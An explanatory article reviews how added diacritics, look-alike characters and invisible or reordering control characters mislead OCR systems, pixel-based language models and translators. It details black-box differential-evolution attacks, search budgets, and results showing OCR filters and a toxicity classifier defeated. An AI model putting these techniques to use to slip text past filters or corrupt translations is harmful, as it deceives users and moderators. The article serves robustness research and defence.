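# How altered characters and diacritics mislead OCR systems and vision transformers

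## How do machines read rendered text, and what is a character-level perturbation?

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of text into encoded text, which a computer can search, copy and edit. For decades it was used mainly on scanned paper. Developers have since built translation and language models that take images of text as their usual input, and people now upload whole pages to general-purpose AI models and ask for a transcript.

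All of these systems can fail on text that a person reads easily. One way to make them fail is a character-level perturbation, which changes a few characters before the text becomes an image. For example, it might add an accent to a letter that normally has none, swap two letters, or substitute a letter from another alphabet that looks nearly the same. The change is to the characters rather than the pixels, so how it looks depends on the font.

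### From code points to pixels

A computer stores the sentence "The problem is old." as 19 numbers, one for each letter, space and full stop. The numbers come from Unicode, the standard that gives each character in the world's writing systems its own number, called a code point. Capital T is U+0054 (the digits are hexadecimal), h is U+0068 and the space is U+0020. According to the Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the standard has room for 1,114,112 code points. The Unicode Consortium (2026) counted 172,808 encoded characters when it released version 18.0 in September.

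A code point has no shape of its own; the font supplies the shape, called a glyph. Rendering turns encoded text into an image. *Uncertainty in Semantic Language Modeling with PIXELS* (2025) describes how the software converts each character code into the index of a glyph in the font, then draws that glyph in the chosen style, size and colour. Rendering "The problem is old." produces a grid of pixels in which the dark ones form the text. Two programs may draw the same string differently, since the Unicode Consortium asks only that the result be legible. An accent that covers six pixels in one font may therefore cover two in another.

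Recovering text from an image is harder than rendering it. A machine that reads the image has only the pixel grid and must work out which code points produced it. Strictly speaking, more than one sequence of code points could have produced the same grid.

### One picture, many encodings

Accented letters are the simplest case. The letter é has its own code point, U+00E9, and is called a precomposed character. A computer can also store it as two code points, a plain e (U+0065) followed by the combining acute accent (U+0301). A combining diacritical mark follows a base letter in the string and is displayed on that letter. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) classes the two spellings of é as canonically equivalent, meaning that they should always look and behave alike when software displays them correctly. Normalisation converts equivalent strings to one agreed spelling.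 Form C uses the precomposed letter and form D the split one, while forms KC and KD also merge characters that differ only in formatting, such as a superscript 5 and an ordinary 5. None of the four removes the accent from the letter, so a defence that relies on normalisation alone leaves added accents in place.

Combining marks can form accented letters that have no code point of their own. Unicode has single code points for é and ä, which French and German need, but not for b with an acute accent, which hardly anyone needs. Even so, b followed by U+0301 is a valid string, and many fonts will draw it. The standard also doesn't limit how many marks may follow one letter, and marks above the letter stack upwards by default. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) counted 256 combining marks in Unicode and used them to attack models that read rendered text.

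Look-alike characters, or homoglyphs, are a second source of ambiguity. In most fonts the Latin o, the Cyrillic о and the Greek omicron are indistinguishable. Unicode encodes them separately because they belong to different scripts and because many older encodings did the same. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives as examples "paypal" with a Cyrillic letter replacing each Latin a, and "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic. Canonical equivalence does not cover such pairs, so normalisation does not convert one character into the other.

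Some characters draw nothing themselves. A zero-width space between two Latin letters changes the string but not the image. The effect of an invisible character depends on the script. In Persian, a zero-width non-joiner changes how the neighbouring letters connect, and it turns one word meaning "names of" into another meaning "a letter". *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a paper on perturbed source code, also covers control characters. One reverses the display order of the text after it, and the backspace character can hide a neighbouring character while both stay in the file.

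The sentence "The problem is old." contains two o's. If each o has three interchangeable versions, nine different strings produce what looks like the same image. Zero-width spaces can be added anywhere and in any number, so there is no upper limit on the number of such strings. Boucher and colleagues call this mismatch between stored and displayed text the visualization gap. A perfect look-alike or an invisible character changes only the stored numbers, so a model that receives the image gets the same input as it would from the original text. An added accent or a swapped pair of letters also changes the pixels.

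### What reads the image

In pipeline OCR, a detector finds the lines or words on the page and a separate recogniser converts each one to text. Tesseract and docTR are well-known examples. Many recognisers use connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The network moves across the line in narrow vertical strips and outputs a character or a blank for each. The program then merges repeats and drops the blanks, so "pp-roobllemm" becomes "problem". *Spanish TrOCR* (2024) lists EasyOCR and PaddleOCR as toolkits that use CTC recognisers by default. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, describe such a system as having essentially no language prior, meaning no expectation of which words and letters are likely regardless of the image.

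Most of the newer designs contain a vision transformer (ViT). Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, could classify photographs by reading each image as a sequence of small square patches. The network flattens every patch into a list of numbers, maps the list to a vector and adds a code for the patch's position. Attention layers then update each patch's vector with information from all the others, weighted by learned measures of relevance. An image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives H × W / P² patches. Older image networks slide small filters over neighbouring pixels, which builds in the assumption that nearby pixels are related. A ViT has to learn most of this from data, and *Spanish TrOCR* reports that accuracy falls steeply if the model isn't first trained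 on synthetic text images.

Microsoft's TrOCR, the standard transformer OCR system in this literature, processes one line of text at a time. It resizes the line to a square of 384 by 384 pixels and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 16 pixels wide (*Extending TrOCR for Text Localization-Free OCR of Full-Page Scanned Receipt Images*, 2022). Because a line of text is much wider than it is tall, the resizing squeezes it sideways. A 19-character line such as "The problem is old." gets a little more than one column of patches per character, but in a 72-character line each column covers three characters.

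After the ViT has encoded the patches, a second transformer, the decoder, writes the output in word pieces. *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that each piece depends on both the image and the pieces before it. Once the decoder has written "prob", for example, "lem" is a likely next piece in English even without evidence from the image. According to *Adapting TrOCR for Printed Tigrinya Text Recognition* (2026), the encoder starts with prior knowledge of visual features and the decoder with prior knowledge of language structure. TrOCR comes in versions with 62, 334 and 558 million parameters.

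A vision-language model (VLM) combines a vision encoder, a full language model, and a connector that translates image features into the language model's internal vectors. It can take a whole page as input and transcribes it when prompted to. Lee and colleagues separate general-purpose VLMs, such as Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-VL-4B, from OCR-specialised ones, such as olmOCR-2 and DeepSeek-OCR-2, whose developers trained them further on documents. They expect the general models to have stronger language priors than the specialised models. This ranking is an untested hypothesis about behaviour, based on how developers train each kind of model.

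Pixel language models take an image of rendered text as input, whereas ordinary language models split text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Unlike the other systems described here, they are not designed for transcription. The best known is PIXEL, from *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022). Its renderer draws the text into a space of 529 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. During training, the system hides some of the patches, an encoder processes the rest, and a decoder tries to redraw the missing ones. Developers then adapt the encoder to tasks such as classifying sentences.

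Small rendering choices affect how well these models perform. Lotz, Salesky and colleagues (2023), in *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models*, observed that existing renderers produce many redundant, almost identical patches. When they rendered text in two-character units instead, a model with 22 million parameters matched the original with 86 million. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) renders each word as a separate image so that the model can generate text word by word. Other groups translate directly from pixels. In all of these models, a misread character shows up as a worse translation or a wrong label rather than a visible typo.

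### Perturbations and attacks

A perturbation need not be an attack. Lee and colleagues shuffled the inner letters of words without using any model to choose the changes ("standard" became "sdanartd"), which measures how well a system handles damaged text in general. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a model errs while a person still understands it. To show that a text is an adversarial example, a researcher needs evidence that the model errs and evidence from human subjects that people still understand the text.

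The perturbation budget is the largest change an attack may make. Boucher and colleagues write it as β and count added marks, from zero to five. For a system that outputs text, the attacker's task is to choose an altered string x′, with at most β marks more than the original x, that minimises

S(M(render(x′)), y)

where M is the model, y the reference output and S a measure of similarity between two texts. Trying everything is out of the question. With 256 marks and 19 places to put them, "The problem is old." has 4,864 variants with a single added mark and on the order of 10¹⁶ with five, so attackers need some method of search.

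How attackers search for a perturbation depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, they have the model's weights and can calculate which pixel changes would raise the error fastest, though there may be no character that produces those pixels. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, so it also works against commercial services. Attackers without access to the outputs can build a perturbation against one model, the source, and try it on another, the target. The perturbation transfers if the target also makes an error.

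Perturbation budgets are easy to misjudge because they come in different units. Five marks in a 19-character sentence affect about a quarter of its characters. Lee and colleagues altered a much smaller share, about 5% of the characters on each page, but that is still roughly 180 changes on an English page of some 3,500 characters.

### Counting errors

The usual measures of a transcript are the character error rate (CER) and the word error rate (WER). Both start from edit distance, the smallest number of substitutions, deletions and insertions that turns one text into the other. *Impact of Ground Truth Quality on Handwriting Recognition* (2023) divides that number by the length of the correct text, the reference:

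error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the counts of the three kinds of edit, and N is the number of characters (for CER) or words (for WER) in the reference. Suppose the page shows "The problem is old." and the output is "The prblem is old." One of the 19 characters is missing, so CER is 5.3%, and one of the four words is wrong, so WER is 25%. Either rate can exceed 100%, because a model that keeps generating text can insert more than the reference contains.

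Combining marks can inflate error counts. If the reference stores é as two code points and the model returns the single precomposed one, a program that compares raw code points counts two errors even though the strings look identical. Normalising both texts first avoids these false errors.

### Two reference texts

Once someone has altered the text, the reference is no longer obvious. If the page shows "The prbolem is old.", with two letters swapped, the scorer can compare the output with the clean original or with the perturbed text as rendered.

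| Output | CER / WER against the clean text | CER / WER against the perturbed text |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is old. | 0% / 0% | 10.5% / 25% |
| The prbolem is old. | 10.5% / 25% | 0% / 0% |
| The prblem is old. | 5.3% / 25% | 5.3% / 25% |

The first output is an example of rewriting, where the system returns the correctly spelled word even though the image shows an altered one. This output gets a perfect score when compared with the clean text but counts as an error when compared with the perturbed text. Only the last output, an ordinary misreading, is wrong against both texts.

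The right reference depends on how the transcript will be used, and legal work can call for either a literal or a clean one. Lee and colleagues list legal documents among those that may need literal transcription, including typos. Boucher and colleagues imagine a legal team that adds marks to the documents it must disclose, so that the other side's OCR garbles them and searches for the marked words find nothing. In that case, the lawyers searching the documents would want a transcript with the clean words.

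Studies differ in which text they score against. Lee and colleagues use the perturbed text, as does *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), a study of ancient Greek editions whose premise is that a faithful system should transcribe even nonsense exactly as printed. With this scoring, a strong language prior raises the CER. Boucher and colleagues compared TrOCR's output with both the perturbed and the original text, but they scored their translation experiments against an ordinary reference translation, so silently repairing the input could only improve the score.

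The choice of reference text can reverse a ranking of systems. In the English pages of Lee and colleagues, the shuffling altered 7.3% of the words. A system that repaired every altered word and made no other mistake would have a WER of 7.3% against the perturbed text and zero against the clean text. For a perfectly literal system, the two rates would be swapped.

Error figures from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, even when both are labelled WER or CER. Besides the reference, studies differ in how they report errors and clean the text. Lee and colleagues report the rise in WER over each model's own score on unaltered pages, in percentage points, while Boucher and colleagues report TrOCR's errors as a raw edit distance, not divided by length. Lee and colleagues also strip special characters from both texts before scoring. This is harmless for swapped letters, but in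 a test of added accents, a cleaning step that also removed the accents would erase the difference being measured.

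## Does reading text as an image protect a model from altered characters?

Researchers proposed rendering as a defence because models that read encoded text fail on changes that people hardly notice. These models never receive the shapes of the letters. Instead, a tokenizer splits the string into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a learned vector for each piece. Changing one code point can change the split. *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* (Salesky, Etter and Post, 2021) gives examples from a vocabulary of about 5,000 pieces. The word "language" is a single piece, but the misspelling "langauge" splits into "la", "ng", "au" and "ge". Replacing one l in "really" with the digit 1 turns one piece into five. The model has learned much less about the fragments than about the whole word. If a character isn't in the vocabulary, many tokenizers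 replace it with an "unknown" placeholder, and the model gets no information about which character it was.

An image of "langauge" looks much like an image of "language", and replacing the Latin o with a Cyrillic о leaves the image unchanged in most fonts. A model that reads the image should therefore be harder to mislead. Developers can either run OCR on the image and pass the text to an ordinary model, or build a model that takes the image directly, without an input tokenizer.

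### How badly models of encoded text fail

In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) measured the gap between people and machines in reading altered text. Their program, VIPER, replaces each character in a text with probability p, using one of several lists of replacements. The easiest list gives each of the 52 upper- and lower-case English letters one replacement, which is the same letter with a diacritic above or below it, such as ĉ for c. A broader list uses Unicode's character names, so "Latin small letter a with grave" can replace "Latin small letter a". The hardest list matches characters only by shape, based on a comparison of 24-by-24-pixel images, so b may replace h.

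Six people with native or near-native English then tried to restore the original sentences. They got 75% of the sentences with accented letters exactly right, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered sentences, where the errors were copying slips such as the wrong kind of quotation mark. When VIPER replaced 80% of the characters, they still recovered at least 93% of them, whichever list it used.

The models did far worse than people. With 40% of characters replaced from the broader list, all three programs for tagging parts of speech fell below 60% of their accuracy on unaltered text. A model that converts spelling to pronunciation lost 40% of its performance when a tenth of the characters changed, and the largest drop on any task was 82%. Performance fell least on a sentence-classification task, by about 30% with 90% of characters replaced. The models' performance curves for accented letters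 were almost identical to those for the broader list, which contains far stranger substitutions, even though the accents barely affected people.

Eger and colleagues also tried an early form of visual input, replacing the vector a model would normally learn for each character with the 576 pixel values of the character's image. This helped a lot with pronunciation but slightly hurt part-of-speech tagging and chunking, the task of grouping words into phrases. Combining it with training on perturbed text worked better. At a replacement rate of 50%, the combination improved tagging by about 20 percentage points, compared with 12 for the training alone. At 90%, chunking was still below 60% of its clean score. One likely reason is that the pixels described each character separately. They also passed through several layers of a language model, which Eger and colleagues suspect weakened their effect.

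VIPER's changes are visible but harmless to a reader. Two years before *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) looked in *Bad Characters* for changes that people cannot see. They used invisible characters, look-alikes, reorderings and deletions, in which a backspace hides an added character. In their reordering example, the screen shows "Send money to account 1234", but the string contains a control character followed by 4321, and the French translation names account 4321.

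The changes were placed using differential evolution, a black-box search method that starts with 32 random candidates, combines them to make new ones and keeps whichever do more harm, for up to ten rounds. The main target was an English–French translation model published by Facebook. Its output was measured with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation. For "And I think about my father.", a single zero-width joiner after the a of "about" cut the score from 100 to 19.3, and the French output contained the word *bout*, meaning "end". Five invisible characters reduced the translation to little more than the word *Et* ("And") repeated.

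Models for other tasks were just as vulnerable. One model labels a pair of sentences according to whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. With five changes, the attackers could make it output the label they wanted up to 80% of the time. Invisible characters failed completely against three of the models, including one for sentiment and one for recognising names, probably because either the tokenizers discarded those characters or the models' training data already included them.

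### OCR as a filter

Boucher and colleagues traced all four attacks to the difference between the stored string and the displayed one, and they recommended OCR as a catch-all defence. The procedure in *Bad Characters* has four steps:

1. A program resolves the control characters, applying the backspaces and putting reordered text into its displayed order.
2. It renders the result as an image, in this case with Unifont, a font that covers most of Unicode.
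3. Tesseract, tuned for that font, reads the image.
4. The translation model receives Tesseract's output in place of the original string.

None of this requires changes to the translation model, so a developer can add it to a system already in use. It should also catch invisible characters that aren't on a blocklist.

They tested the filter on the 500 perturbed sentences they had already made for each kind of attack. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most that used look-alikes. Tesseract misread look-alikes more often than ordinary letters, so the protection weakened as a sentence contained more look-alikes. The filter also lowered BLEU on unaltered sentences by 6.2%, because Tesseract sometimes misreads clean text too.

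These results are good but narrow. Part of the success comes from the first step, which undoes reorderings and deletions before any image exists. More importantly, the search optimised the perturbations against the translation model alone. Nobody reran it with the filter in place, where an attacker would look for characters that Tesseract misreads. *Bad Characters* also deliberately left out visible changes such as added accents, which a correctly working OCR engine will transcribe and pass on to the translation model.

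### Translating directly from the image

Salesky and colleagues removed the tokenizer from the input side of a translation model. Their system draws the whole sentence as one greyscale strip, sized to fit the font and the sentence. A window as tall as the strip moves along it, typically 10 pixels at a time, and cuts out a slice at each step. The window is wider than the step, so neighbouring slices overlap and most letters appear in more than one. At a font size of 10 points, a window about 30 pixels wide holds roughly three characters.

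Each slice goes through one convolutional block, which slides a 3-by-3 filter over the pixels, rescales the results and sets negative values to zero. A linear layer then turns the output into a vector of the size that the translation model expects. The rest of the model is a standard transformer, which takes the sequence of slice vectors instead of token vectors and writes English using an ordinary vocabulary of about 10,000 word pieces. Training adjusts all the parts together, using pairs of sentences and their translations.

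The model's slices are tall and overlapping, and a convolutional block comes before the attention layers, so it is not strictly a ViT. Salesky and colleagues also trained a variant without the convolutional block, which they describe as akin to a ViT, although it kept the tall overlapping slices. This variant scored lower than the convolutional version in all seven languages on the smaller datasets (for Russian, 23.4 BLEU instead of 25.0), but slightly higher on two larger datasets. The noise results all come from the convolutional version, so they are evidence about reading text as images in general more than about ViTs.

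The researchers trained the models on about 200,000 sentences from TED talks per language. On clean text, the image model came close to a carefully tuned token model, scoring higher in German and slightly lower in the other six languages. The researchers then altered randomly chosen words in the test sentences. The table gives BLEU scores before and after they altered every word the change could apply to.

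| Change | Token model | Image model |
|---|---|---|
| Russian, with Latin look-alikes | 25.4 → 1.6 | 25.0 → 22.0 |
| Arabic, with vowel marks added | 32.1 → 1.7 | 31.6 → 25.2 |
| German, two neighbouring letters swapped | 33.6 → 1.9 | 35.1 → 25.9 |
| German, inner letters shuffled | 33.6 → 6.5 | 35.1 → 16.9 |
| German, digits in place of letters | 33.6 → 0.7 | 35.1 → 1.2 |

The image model kept 88% of its score under look-alikes and 80% under Arabic vowel marks, while the token model was useless in both cases. The image model lost 6.4 points under vowel marks, more than the "at most 4" stated in the paper's main text, but this is still modest for a change that affects nearly every word. The marks add only 1 to 5% more dark pixels and mostly preserve the letters' relative positions.

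The last row covers "leetspeak", such as writing 4 for a or 3 for e. People learn this convention, and the digit often looks little like the letter. The image model was more than 5 points ahead with up to 30% of words affected, but both models' performance collapsed when the change affected every possible word. An image model's advantage depends on the altered text looking like the original, not simply on whether a person can read it.

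The image model's advantage came from rendering the text rather than from dividing it into overlapping slices. Salesky and colleagues tested this by training a model on overlapping groups of three characters, stored as text. On German with a swap in half the words, this model scored 10.8, compared with 13.1 for the ordinary token model and 29.4 for the image model.

The size of the benefit depends on what the image model is compared with. A stronger token model, trained with words split in varying ways (BPE-dropout), scored 36.7 BLEU on clean German, compared with the image model's 35.1. It also stayed ahead on the Russian look-alikes and Arabic marks when only a tenth of the words were altered, but fell behind when more were. On French letter swaps, a spellchecker raised the plain token model's score from 2.4 to 23.8, slightly above the image model's 22.0 without one. The spellchecker did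 almost nothing for look-alikes or vowel marks.

On naturally messy text, which researchers had not altered, the large differences in the table nearly disappeared. The image model scored 26.3 on French comments from Reddit, against 26.4 for the token model, and 10.5 against 9.9 on Russian patents, some of which contained stray Latin letters. On German comments it beat the token model by 20.4 to 18.2, but a model that reads text one character at a time scored slightly higher, at 20.7. None of the models had trained on comments or patents, which lowered all the scores.

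### PIXEL against BERT

PIXEL, a 2022 language model that reads text as images, applied the idea behind Salesky and colleagues' translation system to general language tasks. Its encoder is a true ViT. The natural comparison is with BERT, a widely used token model of the time. PIXEL's developers trained it on nearly the same English text as BERT, so the comparison mostly reflects the form of the input. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the tests are now of historical interest.

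*Language Modelling with Pixels* compares PIXEL, which reads text as an image, with BERT on two English tasks, using text altered in about ten ways. The alterations included shuffled letters, missing vowels, keyboard typos and look-alikes from Unicode's list of confusable characters. In part-of-speech tagging, most of them did little harm to either model, but look-alikes cut BERT's accuracy to 38% while PIXEL's stayed above 92%. Both models lost accuracy on the other task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, which depends more on meaning. PIXEL lost less than BERT at the higher noise levels.

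These figures come from single runs, and the researchers applied the perturbations in the final stage of training as well as in the test, so PIXEL had already seen look-alikes. An experiment with fonts in the same paper suggests that this matters. When the researchers adapted PIXEL to a font that replaces every letter with a small picture of an object or animal, it still tagged 93.9% of words correctly, compared with 96.7% in its usual font. The pictures don't resemble the letters, so the model must have learned the new shapes during adaptation. Training on altered text can produce high accuracy in the same way, which doesn't show that a model would be accurate on an alteration it hadn't been trained on. The PIXEL paper also warns that the model can perform poorly when text looks different from its training images and it receives no further training.

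BERT also had that training and still failed on look-alikes. It had little to learn from because many of the substituted characters were not in its vocabulary, so that part of the case for rendering text as images is sound. But rendering came with weaker performance on clean English. On GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, PIXEL averaged 74.1 and BERT 80.0.

### Newer models

PIXEL cannot write text, because its decoder produces pixels. The model in *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (August 2025) avoids this limit by combining image-based input with token output. A tokenizer splits the input, and the system draws each token as a separate image, 50 pixels wide and 20 high, with the letters resized to fit. A linear layer converts each image to a vector, and a transformer predicts the next token in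 the usual way. For comparison, the researchers trained an otherwise similar model with ordinary token vectors on the same data. Each model trained for about five hours on one graphics processor.

They then replaced characters at random and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. With no characters replaced, the image model had a perplexity of 139 and the token model 269. With a tenth replaced, the figures were 185 and 18,581. With half replaced, they were 485 and 79,457, which is about 3.5 times the original perplexity for the image model and nearly 300 times for the token model.

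The comparison depends on a large simplification, which the paper acknowledges: the researchers kept the clean sentence's tokenisation for the image model. If "keeps" was one token before the attack, the system still drew the altered word as a single picture. In real use, the tokenizer would receive the altered string and probably break it into several fragments. The renderer would then draw each fragment separately and enlarge it to fill its own frame, and the resulting images might look nothing like the original word. The experiment shows that rendering whole words as images protects well against random noise. It doesn't show whether this system would have that protection in real use, because the system still splits text with the tokenizer that rendering was supposed to replace.

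*See the Text* (Xing, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeeTok, which replaces the input tokenizer by showing the model the user's instruction as an image. It builds on existing vision-language models that already read text in images well, such as Qwen2.5-VL. The letters are only 7 pixels high, and one 14-by-14-pixel patch holds slightly more than one English token. The model then merges each group of four patches, so it processes 4.43 times fewer units than it would with text tokens. Without further training, Qwen2.5-VL 3B's average score on five benchmarks fell from 37.3 to 27.3 when it was given such images. Xing and colleagues therefore trained small add-on layers on 658,000 instructions, which raised the average to 37.8.

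The results behind that average are uneven. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the adapted model scored 52.5, while the original scored 61.9 with ordinary text. A large gain on one sentiment test, from 28.8 to 44.4, made up the difference. Xing and colleagues found that changes to characters, words and the image itself caused much smaller drops than with text tokens. But at a letter size of 7 pixels, an accent can take up only a pixel or two, so rendering may blur away some marks that a larger font would preserve, and with them distinctions that some languages need.

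MIXAR, an April 2026 model that also works from rendered text, kept 54 to 83% of its clean accuracy at an attack ratio of 0.1, compared with 26 to 56% for token models. The image model clearly did better, although the ranges overlap slightly. It still lost between about a sixth and nearly half of its accuracy.

### Why look-alikes and random changes are an easy test

Much of this evidence concerns look-alikes, which barely test a model that reads images. A perfect look-alike leaves the pixels unchanged, so the model must return the same output, however fragile it is otherwise. Getting the same output confirms that the renderer works as intended, but it is very little evidence of how the network behaves when the pixels do change. The image model's loss of 3 BLEU points on Russian presumably comes from pairs that are similar but not identical.

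Visible changes are more informative, and the results on them are mixed. Image models handled swapped letters fairly well and shuffled letters less well, and they failed on heavy leetspeak. The best evidence on diacritics is the Arabic experiment, but it used a program to add the vowels a reader would expect. Those marks are a normal part of written Arabic and give extra information about the word, whereas a ring below an English t gives no extra information and was probably absent from the training data of a model trained on English.

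Placement matters as much as the kind of change. Except for *Bad Characters*, which ran its search against a model of encoded text, these studies mostly chose positions and replacements at random. Random tests estimate the average damage over all possible changes, which can be low even when a few changes do serious damage, and an attacker needs only one of those. Suppose that 1% of the 4,864 ways to add one mark to "The problem is old." would ruin a model's output. A test that adds one mark at random would miss the harmful ones 99 times out of 100. An attacker who tries 320 marks at random, about as many attempts as the search in *Bad Characters* allowed, has a 96% chance of hitting at least one of them (1 − 0.99³²⁰ ≈ 0.96). A search that uses the results of earlier attempts should need fewer.

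So a model can be robust in every random test described here and still be easy to attack. To find out, researchers must search for harmful marks by targeting the image-reading model itself, as Boucher, Blessing and colleagues did in *When Vision Fails*.

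## How are harmful diacritics found, and how much damage do they do?

*When Vision Fails* partly tests advice that four of its five authors had given in *Bad Characters*, which recommended OCR as a catch-all defence. Boucher, Blessing and colleagues released the preprint in 2023, and it appeared in October 2025 at LAMPS, a workshop on the safety and privacy of large AI models.

In *Bad Characters*, a change had to be invisible or too slight for an ordinary reader to notice. The new study relaxed this rule to attack a system that reads images. An added accent is visible, so the study asked only that people could still read the text. This makes the perturbation budget matter more. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, describes the budget as effectively no constraint on the earlier attacks, because an attacker can keep adding invisible characters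 without anyone noticing. Extra diacritics clutter the sentence, so a limit of five does restrict the attacker.

### Searching by trial and error

The search is black-box and uses differential evolution, the method from *Bad Characters*. Each candidate is a list of pairs, each made up of a mark and the position of the character that will carry it. With a budget of five marks, a candidate has five pairs, or ten numbers. To test a candidate, a program inserts the marks into the string, renders the result as an image, runs the target system on it and scores the output.

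For a transcript or translation, the score measures how similar the output is to the correct text. For a classifier, it is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The attacker wants the lowest possible score in both cases.

The program begins with 32 random candidates and tests them all. In each round, every candidate then faces one challenger. To build the challenger, the program picks three other candidates, a, b and c, and calculates

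a + F × (b − c)

separately for each of the ten numbers, where F is a fixed weight between 0 and 2. This step is called mutation. Suppose, to keep the example short, that each candidate has a single pair, and that the marks are numbered from zero in Unicode order, which makes the tilde 3, the macron 4, the dot above 7 and the caron 12. Candidate a puts a tilde on character 7, b puts a caron on character 30, and c puts a macron on character 10. With F at 0.5, the new mark is 3 + 0.5 × (12 − 4) = 7, and the new position is 7 + 0.5 × (30 − 10) = 17. The result is a dot above character 17.

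Crossover mixes this result with the candidate it will challenge. For each number, the program takes the mutated value with a set probability and otherwise keeps the existing one, but it always takes at least one mutated value. In the selection step, the program tests the challenger and keeps whichever of the two has the lower score. After ten rounds, the attacker takes the lowest-scoring of the 32 survivors, without needing to know why a mark works.

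This arithmetic makes more sense for positions than for marks. Characters 16 and 17 are next to each other on the page, so marks there may have related effects. The order of the list of marks means much less, and a caron and a macron give no reason to try a dot. Mutation may be little better than random at choosing marks.

The pseudocode in *When Vision Fails* contains two slips. It gives the mutation step as a + F × (b − b), where b − b is always zero. In the example, the challenger would inherit the tilde on character 7, and the search could only recombine marks and positions from its first 32 candidates. The last line returns the candidate with the highest score (argmax), although the search is meant to minimise the score, so an attacker who followed it would get the least harmful of the final 32 candidates.

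The zero difference also appears in Boucher and colleagues' earlier *Bad Characters* and in Boucher's 2024 thesis. In those two works, argmax was right for attacks that pushed the output as far as possible from the original or slowed the model down, but wrong for targeted attacks, which had to minimise the distance to a chosen output. The researchers most likely reused the old pseudocode, reversed the objective and forgot to change the last line. The program itself probably returned the right candidate, since the least harmful one would be unlikely to cause the damage they report. The results are weaker evidence against a zero difference in the program, because recombination alone might still find harmful marks. Anyone repeating the attack can check the public code in Boucher's *Diacritics* (2021).

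### How little of the space the search covers

By the study's count, Unicode has 256 combining marks, but its search used only 73 of them (U+0300 to U+0346, U+0360 and U+0361). These include the familiar accents and strokes that run through a letter. The last two marks each stretch over a pair of letters.

A sentence of 40 characters has 73 × 40 = 2,920 possible single insertions. The number of ways to choose five different ones is

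(2,920 × 2,919 × 2,918 × 2,917 × 2,916) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁵

Trying every possible set of marks would take about 56,000 years at a thousand tests per second. The search tests 32 sets at the start and 32 in each of ten rounds, for a total of 352, or about one in every five trillion.

Boucher and colleagues used 32 candidates and ten rounds in *Bad Characters* because the search converged quickly. They described their results as a lower bound, since a longer search would probably have found more harmful changes. The diacritic results are a lower bound for the same reason. For a single mark, an attacker could test all 2,920 insertions and be certain to find the most harmful one, using about eight times as many queries as this search. Adding five marks one at a time, and choosing the most harmful each time, would take about 14,600 queries.

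Neither would take much computing time. In *Bad Characters*, an attack on the translation model took 432 seconds per sentence, a little over a second per query, on graphics processors now about ten years old. At that speed, finding the best single mark would take an hour, and the five-mark version would take five. Running TrOCR on every candidate would add time, but newer hardware would more than make up for it.

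Harmful sets of marks appear to be common, because a search of only 352 tests can find one. If the search were no better than random guessing and succeeded on nine sentences out of ten, about 0.65% of all sets would have to be harmful, which is more than ten trillion sets for a 40-character sentence. If the search improves by using the results of earlier tests, harmful sets could be rarer.

### The damage at five marks

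The researchers attacked five systems with budgets from zero to five marks. They scored the translations with chrF, which compares a translation with a reference translation by counting short runs of characters, usually of one to six. Precision (P) is the share of the output's runs that also occur in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's runs that occur in the output. The program averages each over the different lengths and combines them:

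chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

β is usually 2, which gives recall more weight than precision, and multiplying the result by 100 puts it on a scale from 0 to 100. A wrong word ending costs a translation only a few points in chrF, whereas BLEU counts the whole word as wrong. Even a worthless translation seldom scores near zero, because any two sentences in the same language share many letters and letter pairs.

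F1, the measure for question answering, uses the same formula with β = 1 but counts words instead of runs of characters. If the correct answer is "northern Rhine valley" and the model answers "Rhine valley", precision is 100%, recall is 67% and F1 is 80.

| System | Measure | No marks | Five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrOCR | Edit distance (higher is worse) | 0 | 12 |
| TrOCR, then English–French translation | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 |
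| TrOCR, then toxicity classifier | Accuracy | 87.6% | 31.8% |
| German–English translation from images | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| CANINE, question answering | F1 | 67.6 | 5.0 |

TrOCR's 12 edits would be a character error rate of 30% in a 40-character sentence. The researchers compared the output with both the original sentence and the marked one, which differ by five insertions, so the choice of reference can change the count by at most five. If the 12 edits are measured from the marked text, up to five could come from ignoring the marks, which is what most users would want. If they are measured from the original, up to five could come from copying the marks faithfully. In either case, at least seven edits come from errors other than dropping or copying the marks.

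In the two chained systems, TrOCR filters the input, as Tesseract did in *Bad Characters*. The text models behind it are the Facebook translator and an IBM classifier from that earlier study. The search scored the output of the whole chain, so it could look for marks that TrOCR would misread. OCR filtering had stopped every invisible-character attack in the earlier tests, where the attacker ignored the filter, but here the translator kept only 40% of its clean score.

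Despite these figures, OCR might still offer some protection against diacritics. A fair test would also run the same search on the translator without TrOCR in front of it, but the five systems don't include that setup. OCR remains a good defence against invisible characters, which the new attack does not use.

The classifier labelled comments as toxic or non-toxic. With two marks, its accuracy was already below 50%, worse than chance. An attack can have this effect because it selects marks that cause wrong answers, whereas text too blurred to read would leave the classifier guessing. Some errors were false alarms. The classifier labelled the comment "Pic of the day Wednesday" toxic when the first word had accents.

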